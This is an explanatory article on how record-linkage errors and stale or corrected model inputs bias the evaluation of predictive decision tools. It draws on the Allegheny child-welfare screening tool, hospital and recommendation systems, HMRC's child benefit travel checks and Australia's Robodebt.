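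Missed matches make an outcome look rarer, which can narrow the margin of error, so worse data can make the estimate look more precise. Tahamont and colleagues prove that the narrower margin never makes up for the reduction in the measured effect, so linkage errors always reduce statistical power.

Tahamont and colleagues then tested how much of the loss better linkage could recover, using charges filed in Oregon courts from 1990 to 2012. These records have an identity number showing which charges belong to the same person. The researchers drew simulated trial samples of 500 to 3,000 people from one part of the data and linked them to files of up to a million records from the rest. They varied the share of true matches with a discrepancy, such as a misspelt name, from 10% to 40%.

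Exact matching missed every one of those pairs. An *active learning* program, which selects the hardest pairs and is given the right answers for them, reduced total error from 20% to 12.9% when a fifth of true matches had a discrepancy. A *supervised* model, trained on many pairs with known answers, reduced it to 7.6%. Across the trials with borderline power, active learning corrected an average of 37% of the errors made by exact matching, and the supervised model corrected 62%. Active learning's gains varied widely, and in a few settings it did worse than exact matching. It also lost more accuracy than the supervised model as the court file grew.

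Tahamont and colleagues conclude that researchers should abandon exact matching, but that advice suits common outcomes better than rare ones. The table shows how large a trial must be, relative to one with perfect records, to detect a fall of one fifth in the outcome. It applies the standard sample-size formula to Tahamont and colleagues' error rates for the case where a fifth of true matches have a discrepancy.

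| Linkage | Missed matches | False matches | Outcome falls from 50% to 40% | From 10% to 8% | From 1% to 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 20% | 0% | 1.46 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Active learning | 12.5% | 0.4% | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Supervised model | 7.4% | 0.2% | 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.34 |

For an outcome that affects 1% of people, exact matching needs the smallest trial, although its total error is the highest. As with measured recall, false matches are most harmful when the outcome is rare. At a rate of 0.4%, they make up almost a third of the recorded outcomes and add noise to both groups. The error rates might differ for an outcome this rare. The Oregon test also probably understates false matches, because Tahamont and colleagues dropped records that agreed on every field but had different identity numbers.

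### A trial of an algorithm in child protection

Trials of real decision tools depend on linked outcomes too. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could see an algorithm's score for each child, based on the predicted risk that the child would enter foster care within two years.

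Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which they linked to the children by full name, date of birth and gender. Among children whose social workers could see the scores, hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%.

The estimated match probability was at least 95% for nearly all the children, which limits false matches but doesn't show how many hospital records the linkage missed. Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospitals across the whole state because families move. Of the visits they found, 14% were outside the county, so linking only to local hospitals would have missed them. If the errors were equally common in both groups, they made the 6-point fall look too small, so they can't explain the benefit. Randomisation makes equal errors likely at the start of the trial, but an investigation could later have changed how easily a family's records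 could be linked.

### When people who don't link drop out

Unlike the county, many studies use the link to fetch a value, such as a test result, and drop anyone who doesn't link. Robach and colleagues, in *Causal Record Linkage*, work out how this affects an estimate. In their set-up, one file holds people's traits and treatment, another holds their later outcomes, and the analyst estimates the effect from the linked pairs. They split the bias into two parts:

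bias = (estimate − effect among linked people) + (effect among linked people − effect among everyone).

The difference in the first bracket is *attenuation bias*, which comes from false matches. A false match can give a treated person the outcome of someone who had no treatment. If false matches are random, the outcomes they attach are unrelated to treatment, so when 10% of the links are false, the measured effect is 90% of the effect among linked people. Robach and colleagues prove that the loss is no larger than this unless false matches join people from opposite treatment groups more often than people from the same group.

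The difference in the second bracket is *sampling bias*. The linked sample contains too many people with distinctive details, which biases the measured effect when the treatment works better or worse for them than for others.

Suppose the county measured evictions with a follow-up survey of all tenants and dropped those it couldn't link. Visits reduce evictions by 3 points among tenants with distinctive details and by 1 point among the rest. Each group makes up half the tenants, so the true effect is 2 points. A loose cut-off links 95% of the distinctive tenants and 75% of the others, and 10% of its links are false. The effect among linked tenants is about 2.1 points, and the false links reduce the estimate to 1.9. A strict cut-off makes no false links but links only 90% of the distinctive tenants and 30% of the others. Its estimate is 2.5 points, which is further from the true effect than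 the loose cut-off's estimate.

Estimates of cause and effect rest on several assumptions, and linkage errors do not threaten them all equally.

| Assumption | What it requires | What linkage does to it |
|---|---|---|
| *Consistency* | The outcome on file is the one that followed from this person's own treatment | False matches break it |
| *Positivity* | Every type of person appears both with and without treatment | Missed matches can break it in small samples |
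| *Conditional exchangeability* | Among people with the same known traits, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it | It still holds if it held before linking |
| *S-admissibility* | The analyst can carry the effect from the linked people over to everyone | It fails unless false matches are negligible or the linking fields include every relevant trait |

Positivity can fail because people with common identifying details drop out of the linked sample. Robach and colleagues describe a sample with no untreated Hispanic women left because the linker could not link any of them with confidence. Conditional exchangeability still holds because attaching the wrong treatment label to a woman's record doesn't change how she would have responded to either treatment.

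Their results assume that both files are random samples from the same population. A file that lists only bad outcomes, such as the county's court file, doesn't meet that condition, so the formula with sensitivity and specificity is more appropriate for it.

### When to give up the analysis

Robach and colleagues recommend trying a range of cut-offs. At each one, the analyst estimates the share of false links, counts the treated and untreated people who remain, and measures how much their traits differ from those of the original sample. The analyst then picks the strictest cut-off before that difference begins to grow, as long as enough people remain in each group (at least 100 in their own application).

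Robach and colleagues prefer a fairly strict linkage cut-off because statistical methods can often adjust for a linked sample that differs from the original, but the methods they tested cannot remove the effect of false matches. They advise using caution or abandoning the analysis when false matches are not under control. They also advise stopping if controlling false matches leaves too few people, or people too unlike the original sample. Robach and colleagues give no maximum share of false links and leave that judgement to each study.

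The procedure was tested on a US study of women's health in which identity numbers showed the correct links. The aim was to estimate whether taking up exercise changes the level of a hormone, and 1,194 women appeared in both files. Among the correctly linked women, the average effect was −18 on a rescaled measure. At the recommended cut-off of 0.82, about 500 links remained, 10% of them false. Most methods that adjusted for the women's traits then gave estimates within 17 of the correct figure, but a simple comparison of averages, without any adjustment, was wrong by about 50. At a cut-off of 0.95, the estimated effect was +15, so an analyst who trusted the strictest linkage would have concluded that exercise raises the hormone.

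These are point estimates without confidence intervals. Robach and colleagues explain that the usual resampling method for measuring uncertainty isn't valid for linked samples of this kind, and they leave the problem open.

### How often do linkage errors matter in published research?

*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Bodawatte Gedara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies that had measured how linkage errors change research findings. Of these, 11 (85%) reported a considerable impact. Five of the 11 concerned hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event happens in different groups, two concerned odds ratios, and four concerned rates or simple ratios. False matches reduced the estimated effects. Missed matches made the estimates less precise and excluded some groups more than others.

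The review covers only 13 studies, and they are probably not typical. Its systematic search covered one medical database and found seven of them. Monchka and colleagues found the other six through reference lists and by hand. Researchers are more likely to study linkage errors in data where they expect trouble, and a finding that the errors made no difference may be harder to publish. The review is a one-page abstract that doesn't define "considerable" or report the size of the changes. It shows that linkage errors can alter findings in several kinds of analysis, but the 85% figure isn't an estimate of how many linked studies are wrong.

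### When errors exaggerate an effect

The attenuation formula holds when both groups in a trial have the same error rates. Linkage errors can also make an effect look larger than it is, although researchers sometimes use the formula to justify treating any measured effect as a minimum.

In the county's follow-up survey, for example, the people who are easiest to link also benefit most. Robach and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data where the treatment worked best for people with rare traits. With a strict cut-off, only about 3% of the links were false, but the standard estimates were still too high.

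Linkage errors can also exaggerate the average effect when a treatment helps one group and harms another, and the linkage works better for the group that benefits. Suppose visits reduce evictions by 6 points in one half of the county but raise them by 2 points in the other, where they provoke landlords into going to court sooner. The true average is a fall of 2 points. If the linkage finds 95% of evictions in the first half and 50% in the second, with no false matches, the measured fall is 2.35 points. Tahamont and colleagues show that this requires effects in opposite directions. If visits help in both halves, different error rates can only shrink the measured average.

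Linkage errors can bias comparisons between organisations more easily than randomised comparisons, because without randomisation the quality of the records may differ between the groups. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* reports simulations of bloodstream infection rates in two children's intensive care units. Random errors in both units' data had no significant effect on the difference between their rates. When the errors were concentrated in one hospital, its infection rate looked lower than it was, and the difference between the units looked larger. If the county compared its eviction rate with that of a neighbour that doesn't use the model, worse linkage in the county could be mistaken for a benefit of the model.

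Linkage errors can also bias a randomised trial if the treatment changes how easily records link. Suppose caseworkers who visit tenants enter the tenants' new addresses in the county's file, while court orders carry the old ones. The linkage then finds only 60% of evictions among visited tenants, compared with 80% among everyone else. If the visits prevent nothing, both groups have 500 evictions. If 300 of the model group's evictions are among visited tenants, the linked data contain 400 evictions in the comparison group and 340 in the model group. The office would wrongly conclude that the model had prevented 60 evictions.

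If the visits instead make court orders easier to find, they will look less effective than they are. With the rates used earlier, 95% for visited tenants and 70% for the rest, visits that prevent 100 evictions would appear to prevent 20, and visits that prevent none would appear to cause 75.

The county can avoid this problem by linking both groups on the names and addresses it held before it drew lots. Ferman and Finamor's method likewise assumes that treatment does not affect the details used to find a person's record. This assumption is easy to break by accident, because an office that links its files at the end of a trial will normally use the most recent address it has.

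## What if the model's inputs were wrong when it decided?

When the county tests its model at the end of the year, it will probably use the tenant files as they are then. By that time, staff will have corrected mistakes, filled in blanks and added late payments, so the files will no longer match what the model received when it scored each tenant. *As-seen inputs* are the values the model received when it decided, including any errors. *Recalculated inputs* are values for the same fields, worked out later from corrected or updated records.

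The inputs can be right or wrong at the decision, and right or wrong again at the evaluation.

| Inputs at the decision | Inputs in the evaluation | What the evaluation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The pipeline as it ran, which is also the model at its best |
| Right | Wrong, because someone has since overwritten or deleted a field | A system that never ran, usually worse than the real one |
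| Wrong | Right | A system that never ran, usually better than the real one |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same errors | The pipeline as it ran |

Suppose a faulty query returned zero rent arrears for a random fifth of the tenants on the day of scoring, so the model gave all of them low scores. The office visits everyone above a fixed score, which is now 800 tenants instead of 1,000, and the visits again change nothing. Of those 800 tenants, 480 lose their homes. Precision is still 60%, but recall is only 48%.

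A year later, with the query fixed, the office reruns the model on the repaired files. It gets 1,000 flags, 600 of them correct, and reports a recall of 60%. That figure counts 120 tenants as found even though nobody visited them before they lost their homes.

The as-seen inputs give 48%, which is what the office achieved. But a weaker model with a sound query could also produce 48%, and a manager who saw only this figure might pay for a new model that would receive the same zeros. The office needs both tests because the as-seen result measures how well it served the tenants, and the 12-point gap between the two results shows how much of the loss came from the data.

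### Recalculated inputs can contain the future

Recalculated inputs can mislead even when nothing in the pipeline has broken, because later records include facts that nobody had at the time.

*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) traced a published result to revisions in the input data. ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting software, appeared to beat the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by 11% at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. The CDC's combined forecast used each week's figures as they stood at the time, while ERA's test used the final figures, after hospitals had revised many of them. Where the latest figure was later revised by no more than 1%, the two forecasts were equally good. Where it was revised by more than a quarter, ERA's error was 31% lower than the CDC's. A revised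 version of ERA forecast the next season in real time and led the rankings for all three diseases covered, so the method may well be good, although the first test couldn't show that.

An evaluator can also have data that the decision-maker lacked. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, studied the weather-based forecasts that traders use in Britain's electricity auctions. Archives label each forecast with the time its weather model started, but the forecast comes out hours later. An analyst who picks the latest forecast labeled with a time before the auction closed will often get one that no trader had. For a widely used American weather model and the day-ahead auction, this happened on 99.8% of summer days but only 0.6% of winter days, so an analyst who checked only winter days would have found almost nothing wrong. The difference arises because the auction closes an hour earlier by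 universal time in summer.

These unavailable forecasts ranged from 24% more accurate to 9% less accurate than the ones traders had, depending on the season, the auction and the quantity being forecast. Some were less accurate because the quality of the vendor's demand forecasts varies over the day, so a later one isn't always better. An evaluator therefore can't assume that recalculated inputs make a model look better and simply lower its score to compensate.

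An evaluator cannot always recover the inputs the model saw when it decided. Alfalah watched one forecast keep changing for 100 minutes after it came out, and the archive stores only the final values.

### One hospital model scored on two sets of inputs

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared live data with data extracted later for a model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored adult inpatients at the University of Michigan daily on live data. Clinical staff never saw the scores, so the scores couldn't affect who fell ill. The researchers later extracted data for the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research warehouse, where records arrive a day to a week late and in tidier form, and scored the patients again.

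The model's AUC was 0.767 on the live inputs and 0.783 on the re-extracted ones. In the previous year's test, which also used warehouse data, it was 0.778. A hospital that compared only the old test with the live result would see a fall of 0.011 and might blame a change in its patients. Ötles and colleagues split the fall in two:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016.

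The first bracket measures the effect of changing the year while keeping the same data source, and the second measures the effect of changing the data source for the same patients. By this account, the new year's patients were slightly easier to rank, and the live data caused the whole drop in performance.

The differences are small, and with 188 infections the confidence interval for the overall fall runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so chance could explain it. The individual scores are more informative. The live and warehouse scores correlated at 0.9 overall, but for 46 patients they differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 41 of these patients, the live system had failed to run on many days of the stay. These 46 patients barely affect an average over 26,864 stays, but the warehouse test evaluated them on scores very different from the ones the live system gave them.

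Careful engineering may reduce the differences between live and warehouse data without removing them. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a clinical model whose builders matched every live input to its counterpart in the data warehouse and still found that the distributions differed once the model was running.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

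Nobody in the hospital acted on the scores, but workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, acted on wrong scores for months. The county later let researchers study what the workers had done.

When someone calls the county's child welfare hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to *screen in* the referral, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the worker a risk score. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, describes it as an estimate of the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The original version used one model to predict removal and another to predict a further referral, and converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20. The worker saw the highest score across both models and all the children in the call. If any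 child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn the referral away.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the database queries fetching the model's inputs in real time wrongly returned zero for some counts and yes-or-no indicators. The model could therefore score a family with a record in some county system as if it had none. The *shown score* is the one the worker saw, based on as-seen inputs, and the *assessed score* is the one the researchers later calculated from recalculated inputs. The two scores were equal or close in most cases, but some were far apart, and in some cases the difference meant that families wrongly received the mandatory label or wrongly went without it.

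The researchers left out calls without a score, calls the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals.

| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All referrals, both before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory, but not mandatory on the assessed score | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, assessed score higher | almost 60% |
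| Shown score of 11 to 15, assessed score equal or lower | about 30% |

The workers did use the tool. Before they had it, they screened in 58% of the referrals that would have had an assessed mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But their decisions followed the assessed score, which they never saw, more closely than the score they were shown. When the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low, they screened in high-risk families about as often as when the label was correct.

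The workers did less well when the score was too high. Of the families mislabelled as mandatory, 57% still got an investigation. The 66% rate covers all the families shown as mandatory, including the mislabelled ones, so the rate for correctly labelled families must be somewhat higher, and the workers did tell the two groups apart. Outside the top scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that workers discounted a score that was too high.

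### Why the workers could compensate

The workers had sources that the broken queries didn't affect. They heard the call, and they could read the family's history in the county's data system, including past child welfare cases that the model had received as zeros. They had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would manage as well. The screen may also have helped by showing a score without the inputs behind it, so workers had no wrong summary to use in place of the records. But a worker who saw "previous referrals: 0" for a family with a long case history might have reported the fault sooner.

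The asymmetry in the results fits this account. A worker who opens the file immediately sees a past case that the score doesn't reflect. Noticing that a score is too high is harder, because the worker has to judge that the file contains too little to justify it.

A less flattering explanation is that the workers were mostly making up their own minds. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores, attended to very high and very low ones, and explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to fit a score. If Allegheny's workers behaved similarly, wrong mid-range scores did little damage because correct ones would also have had little effect. Their decisions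 would then agree with the assessed score only because both drew on the same family history.

The study can't settle this, for reasons that De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly acknowledge:

- It is retrospective. Nobody assigned the errors at random or varied what the workers could see, so the reasons for their success are conjecture from the data and from talks with county staff.
- The researchers couldn't reproduce the glitch on referrals from before August 2016. They therefore don't know what the wrong scores would have been for those families, or how workers treated similar families without seeing a wrong score.
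- The benchmark is the assessed score, which is itself a prediction and not the truth about a child.

Another weakness of the benchmark is that it uses recalculated inputs. Records change as a case develops. For example, the person named as the perpetrator may be different by the time the score is recalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes matter less than the zeros. But a family that the county investigates will probably gain more new entries than one it turns away. If those entries raise the recalculated score, workers will appear to have spotted a risk that was recorded because of their own decision.

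Decisions made after the investigations give some independent support. Among screened-in referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. The social worker who had visited the family's home made that decision.

Measuring the results of the whole process avoids the benchmark problem but, like the 48% recall, doesn't show which part produced them. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 20,000 children referred under a later version of the tool with about 31,000 referred before any tool existed. Investigated families in the later group were 8 percentage points less likely to be accepted for services. Acceptance had also fallen for a class of referrals for which the tool isn't used, so they attribute at least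 some of the decline to changes in policy and practice.

### When the same error reaches both the inputs and the outcomes

A wrong input normally lowers measured accuracy, because the model's scores get worse and comparing them with the outcome file reveals the errors. The comparison doesn't reveal an error when the same mistake corrupts both the input and the outcome file, as when the county's master identity table merges two people.

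Suppose the table links 5% of tenants, chosen at random, to someone else's file. For these 500 tenants, both the score and the recorded outcome belong to the other person, so the model appears to do as well on them as on everyone else, with a measured precision of 60%.

The caseworkers, however, visit the tenants and not the strangers. Of the 1,000 flagged tenants, 950 have the right file, and 570 of them lose their homes. The other 50 were flagged on someone else's history. They are in effect a random draw from the county, where one tenant in ten is evicted, so five of them lose their homes. True precision is 575 of 1,000, or 57.5%. In general, if a share *e* of people have a stranger's file, the model's precision on correct files is *P* and a share *b* of everyone has the outcome,

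true precision = (1 − *e*) × *P* + *e* × *b*.

The same 5% error rate gives a different result depending on where it enters.

| Tenants attached to a stranger's record for | True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome only | 60% | 57.5% |
| The inputs only | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Both, with the same stranger | 57.5% | 60% |

An error in the outcomes alone makes a sound system look worse than it is. An error in the inputs alone does harm, but an as-seen test measures it correctly. An error in both does the same harm and doesn't show up in the score. Recalculating the inputs doesn't help, because the office would look them up through the same table and get the same strangers' records.

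Errors of this sort fall unevenly, so the difference can be larger than 2.5 points for some groups. If the table mixes up 20% of tenants in one group and the other figures stay the same, true precision for that group is 50%, but an auditor measures 60% in every group and reports that the model treats them alike.

The office can detect a shared error only with information that didn't pass through the table. A caseworker who visits the tenant and learns there are no arrears has such information. Allegheny's workers could overrule the zeros because the data system held the right history. If a false match had put another family's history into that system, the workers would have read the same wrong history as the model, and only the call could have given them a reason to doubt it.

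### What faulty logs do to estimates of a policy's value

An as-seen test requires saved inputs. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) measured what happens when the saved copy is wrong. They had built a system at Microsoft that chose news stories for the MSN homepage, and they wanted to use its logs to estimate how well a different *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) would have done.

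The method depends on the system sometimes choosing at random. For each decision, the log stores the situation, the action, the probability with which the system chose that action, and the result. The analyst takes the decisions on which the new policy would have chosen the same action, divides each result by the logged probability, adds up the answers, and divides the sum by the total number of logged decisions. A click on a story that the system showed with probability 0.1 counts as ten clicks, to make up for the nine times in ten when the system showed something else. If the logs are correct, the estimate is right on average, and no one has to run the new policy on real users.

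Agarwal and colleagues randomly split a day of MSN logs into 80% training and 20% test records, then added faults they had seen in practice to the training records. They trained a policy and estimated its value on those records, then compared the estimate with the policy's value on the untouched test records. With correct logs, the two values were within 5% of each other.

| Fault | How they simulated it | Factor between the two estimates |
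|---|---|---|
| Another process changed an input after the decision | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Results arrived sooner for some actions than for others | Moved clicks on the two most popular stories ahead of the rest | 1.3 |
| An input was missing | Removed users' demographic details | 2.4 |
| The log kept an editor's choice with the probability of the system's choice | Overrode 10% of the actions | 3.0 |
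| The chosen action leaked into the inputs | Added a field that marked the chosen story | 8.7 |

The last fault is the worst because the marker only exists after the choice. A policy trained on such a log can learn to rely on the marker, which will be missing when a new reader arrives. The fourth fault has an exact counterpart in Allegheny, where a supervisor could approve an override. If a county logged the final decision but kept the details of the tool's recommendation, an analyst would credit the tool with decisions that people had made.

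The factors come from one day on one news site, so they are weak evidence about other systems. The remedy that Agarwal and colleagues recommend has lasted better. It is *logging at the point of decision*, in which the software that makes the choice also records the inputs, action and probability at that moment. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale (2026)* describes frozen copies of the inputs as the industry's standard practice for training recommendation models.

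### Late events and stale values

*USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the storage system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where the user histories that models read grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025. Saving a full copy of the history for every decision is now too expensive. Yet ByteDance's engineers often see a model improve in offline tests and then do worse with live users, and Zhu and colleagues name a mismatch between the histories used in testing and those used live as a primary cause.

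As a compromise, ByteDance saves the most recent part of each history and rebuilds the rest, which works only if the rebuilding leaves out events that arrived late. In its example, a user performs actions 2 to 8 in order, but a network delay holds up actions 4 and 5, so the model bases its decision on 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. A program that later rebuilds the history by the time of each action returns all seven. ByteDance therefore gives every action a second number that marks when it arrived, and the program drops anything that arrived after the decision.

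The county could do the same by storing two dates for every record, the date the change took effect and the date the office received it. If a benefit cut took effect on 1 March and reached the office on 20 March, a model that scored the tenant on 10 March couldn't have used it. If the file had only the first date, the recalculated inputs for 10 March would wrongly include the cut.

An input can also be out of date when the model decides. Many systems compute inputs such as "payments in the last ten minutes" on a fixed cycle and store the result for the model to read. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, calculates how old such a value can be. If data take 15 seconds to arrive and the system recalculates every 10 seconds, the stored value is always between about 15 and 25 seconds old, plus a small reading delay. The value is therefore usable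 about half the time if a decision requires data no more than 20 seconds old, and never usable if the limit is 14 seconds.

Rajula tested a system that replaces any value older than a set tolerance with the last acceptable one. In a simulation, raising the tolerance from 50% to 51% of the greatest possible age cut the share of wrong decisions from 92% to about 10%, and at 52% it was 0.4%. On a real pipeline, the error rate fell from 35% at a tolerance of 45% to 1.5% at 50% and zero at 55%. A fixed rule made the decisions on invented events, so the error rates don't carry over to other systems, but the sudden drop follows from the arithmetic. A small delay that pushes a system past such a threshold can do much more damage than an earlier delay of the same size.

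Another of Rajula's findings matters more to evaluators. At one setting, a certain input was never too old in the simulation but was too old on 60% of requests in the real pipeline. The simulated model had always read the store just after a refresh, because the reads and refreshes ran on the same one-second clock. When Rajula randomised the timing, the simulation also gave 60%. An office that runs its tests each morning, straight after the nightly update, will likewise test on fresher data than a caseworker gets in the afternoon.

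*Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's prediction error on Instagram Reels was 5% to 12% worse in live use than in training. This was partly because training computed each video's data afresh, while the live model read a stored copy that might be hours old or missing. Meta's engineers changed the evaluation to read the stored copy too, so that stale or missing entries worsen the test score before release. The gap shrank from 12.1% to 1.6% for one prediction task and from 5.2% to 3.4% for another, though other changes to the system also contributed.

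### Finding the faulty stage by substitution

Once an as-seen test shows that a pipeline does worse than its model should, the next step is to find the stage responsible. The usual method is to replace one stage's output with correct data, rerun the later stages, and see how much the result improves.

Ötles and colleagues did this with groups of inputs. On data from the first half of their study, the live AUC was 0.769. Swapping in the warehouse version of patients' past medications raised it to 0.787, the largest gain. Current medications raised it to 0.774 and the patient's locations in the hospital to 0.772. The effect of past medications was surprising, since they shouldn't change. But to cover the last 90 days, the live system had to use a different source for records that hadn't yet reached the warehouse.

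When stages interact, the results of such swaps depend on their order. Suppose the county's model flags a tenant only if its inputs show both rent arrears and a cut in benefits. The matching step loses the benefit records of half the tenants, and a query independently returns zero arrears for 40% of tenants. With correct data, the model would flag 600 of the tenants who later lose their homes.

| Stages given correct data | Evictions flagged |
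|---|---|
| Neither | 180 |
| Matching only | 360 |
| Arrears query only | 300 |
| Both | 600 |

If the office repairs the matching first, it gains 180, and repairing the query then gains 240, so the query looks like the bigger problem. If it repairs the query first, it gains 120, and repairing the matching then gains 300, so the matching looks far worse. Neither order is the right one for comparing the two problems. Each repair gains more when it comes second because a tenant needs both records to get a flag.

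Two faults can also hide each other's effects. If the model flags a tenant who shows either sign, the two faults together reduce the count from 600 to 480, but repairing either one restores all 600, so whichever is repaired first seems to account for the whole loss. An engineer who starts with a clean pipeline and introduces each fault separately will find that neither alone lowers the count.

A fair way to divide the credit is to average each stage's gain over every possible order of repair. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. In the first example, it is 240 for the matching and 180 for the query. Calculating it requires a run for every combination of repaired and unrepaired stages, which is 4 runs for two stages and 32 for five. For an office deciding what to fix, the table of combinations is more useful than the averages, because it shows that repairing only one stage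 gains less than its average suggests.

A swap can also mislead when the replacement data are too good. The Michigan model was trained on warehouse records, so warehouse values may have helped partly because they resembled its training data. Some may also have included entries that staff backdated after the model had run, which even a repaired live system could not have supplied. The replacement should be the value that a working version of the faulty stage would have produced on the day, which is another reason to store arrival dates.

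Human decisions are the only stage of the pipeline that nobody can rerun. Researchers in Allegheny could recalculate every score, but they could not determine what a worker would have decided after seeing the correct one.

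## What has happened when governments acted on mismatched records?

Allegheny's call workers could hear the caller and read the family's file before acting on a wrong score. In the four programmes below, a match between files led directly to a suspended payment, a debt, a disclosed address or a demand for proof of citizenship.

| Programme | Files joined | How it picked people | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
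| UK child benefit checks, from 2024 | Benefit claims and airline passenger data | Fixed rule: apparently abroad for 12 weeks or more | Return journeys missing, cancelled trips included |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015 to 2019 | Yearly tax records and fortnightly benefit claims | Fixed rule: yearly pay spread evenly over the fortnights | Correct yearly totals turned into false fortnightly incomes |
| US tax addresses for immigration enforcement, 2025 | Tax records and a list of 1.2 million people | Fixed rules: mostly exact matching | Invalid addresses accepted, trivial differences in spelling rejected |
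| US voter roll checks (SAVE), from 2025 | Voter rolls, Social Security and immigration records | Lookup by number, name and date of birth | Blank or outdated citizenship entries |

The British, Australian and tax programmes used no learned model. It is unclear whether one plays any part in SAVE.

### Child benefit and airline data

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office sent back the details of those who, according to airline data, had been away for at least 12 weeks. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) covers the programme after the pilot.

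Airline data record who intended to fly. A claimant who cancels a trip appears to have left the UK, and one who flies out and returns by ferry appears never to have come back. HMRC knew this, so in its pilot experienced staff first searched the payroll tax system for signs of a UK job. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspended each claimant's payments while it asked for proof of residence, and found 61% of the claimants ineligible. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full programme would return £14 for every £1 spent.

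For the rollout in August 2025, HMRC dropped the payroll check because experienced staff weren't available and it thought the check was too complicated for temporary staff. The Home Office search now covered five years of travel instead of one, but HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun. Travellers to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

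| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's 61% therefore came from a process that HMRC no longer used. The 527 people whom the payroll check cleared in the pilot never lost a payment, while the 5,327 in the rollout lost payments and got them back later. The missing check doesn't explain the whole decline, because the ineligible share still fell from 61% to 49% when the people it cleared are excluded. HMRC attributes this to its later decision to accept proof by telephone, which the auditors think probably lowered the standard of evidence.

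Some errors were predictable. People in Northern Ireland often fly out and return through Ireland, crossing the land border, where the Home Office had a documented gap in its data. Other flagged claims were for children born after the supposed absence, an error that comparing the two dates would have caught.

A surge in phone calls, press reports and letters from members of parliament exposed the problem in October. HMRC had opened only about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September, when it began to scale up. If those cases resembled the rest, running the old payroll check on them would have cleared more than 400 people and revealed the fault before most claimants received a letter.

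HMRC says in its defence that staff, not a computer, decided each suspension, and that claimants could ask for a reconsideration and then appeal. It brought back a simpler payroll check within weeks and apologised. It has told Parliament that it backdated the payments of everyone it confirmed as eligible. It still expects to save £60 million from the first rollout. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. The auditors criticised how HMRC managed the change but said it should keep trying such methods.

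### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme could create a false debt from accurate records. The benefits agency, Centrelink, compared the earnings people declared each fortnight with the yearly pay employers reported to the tax office. When the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the yearly pay evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then has no work and claims benefits for the second half. She declares everything correctly. Averaging her pay over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The records are matched to the right person and the yearly total is correct, but averaging that total introduces the error.

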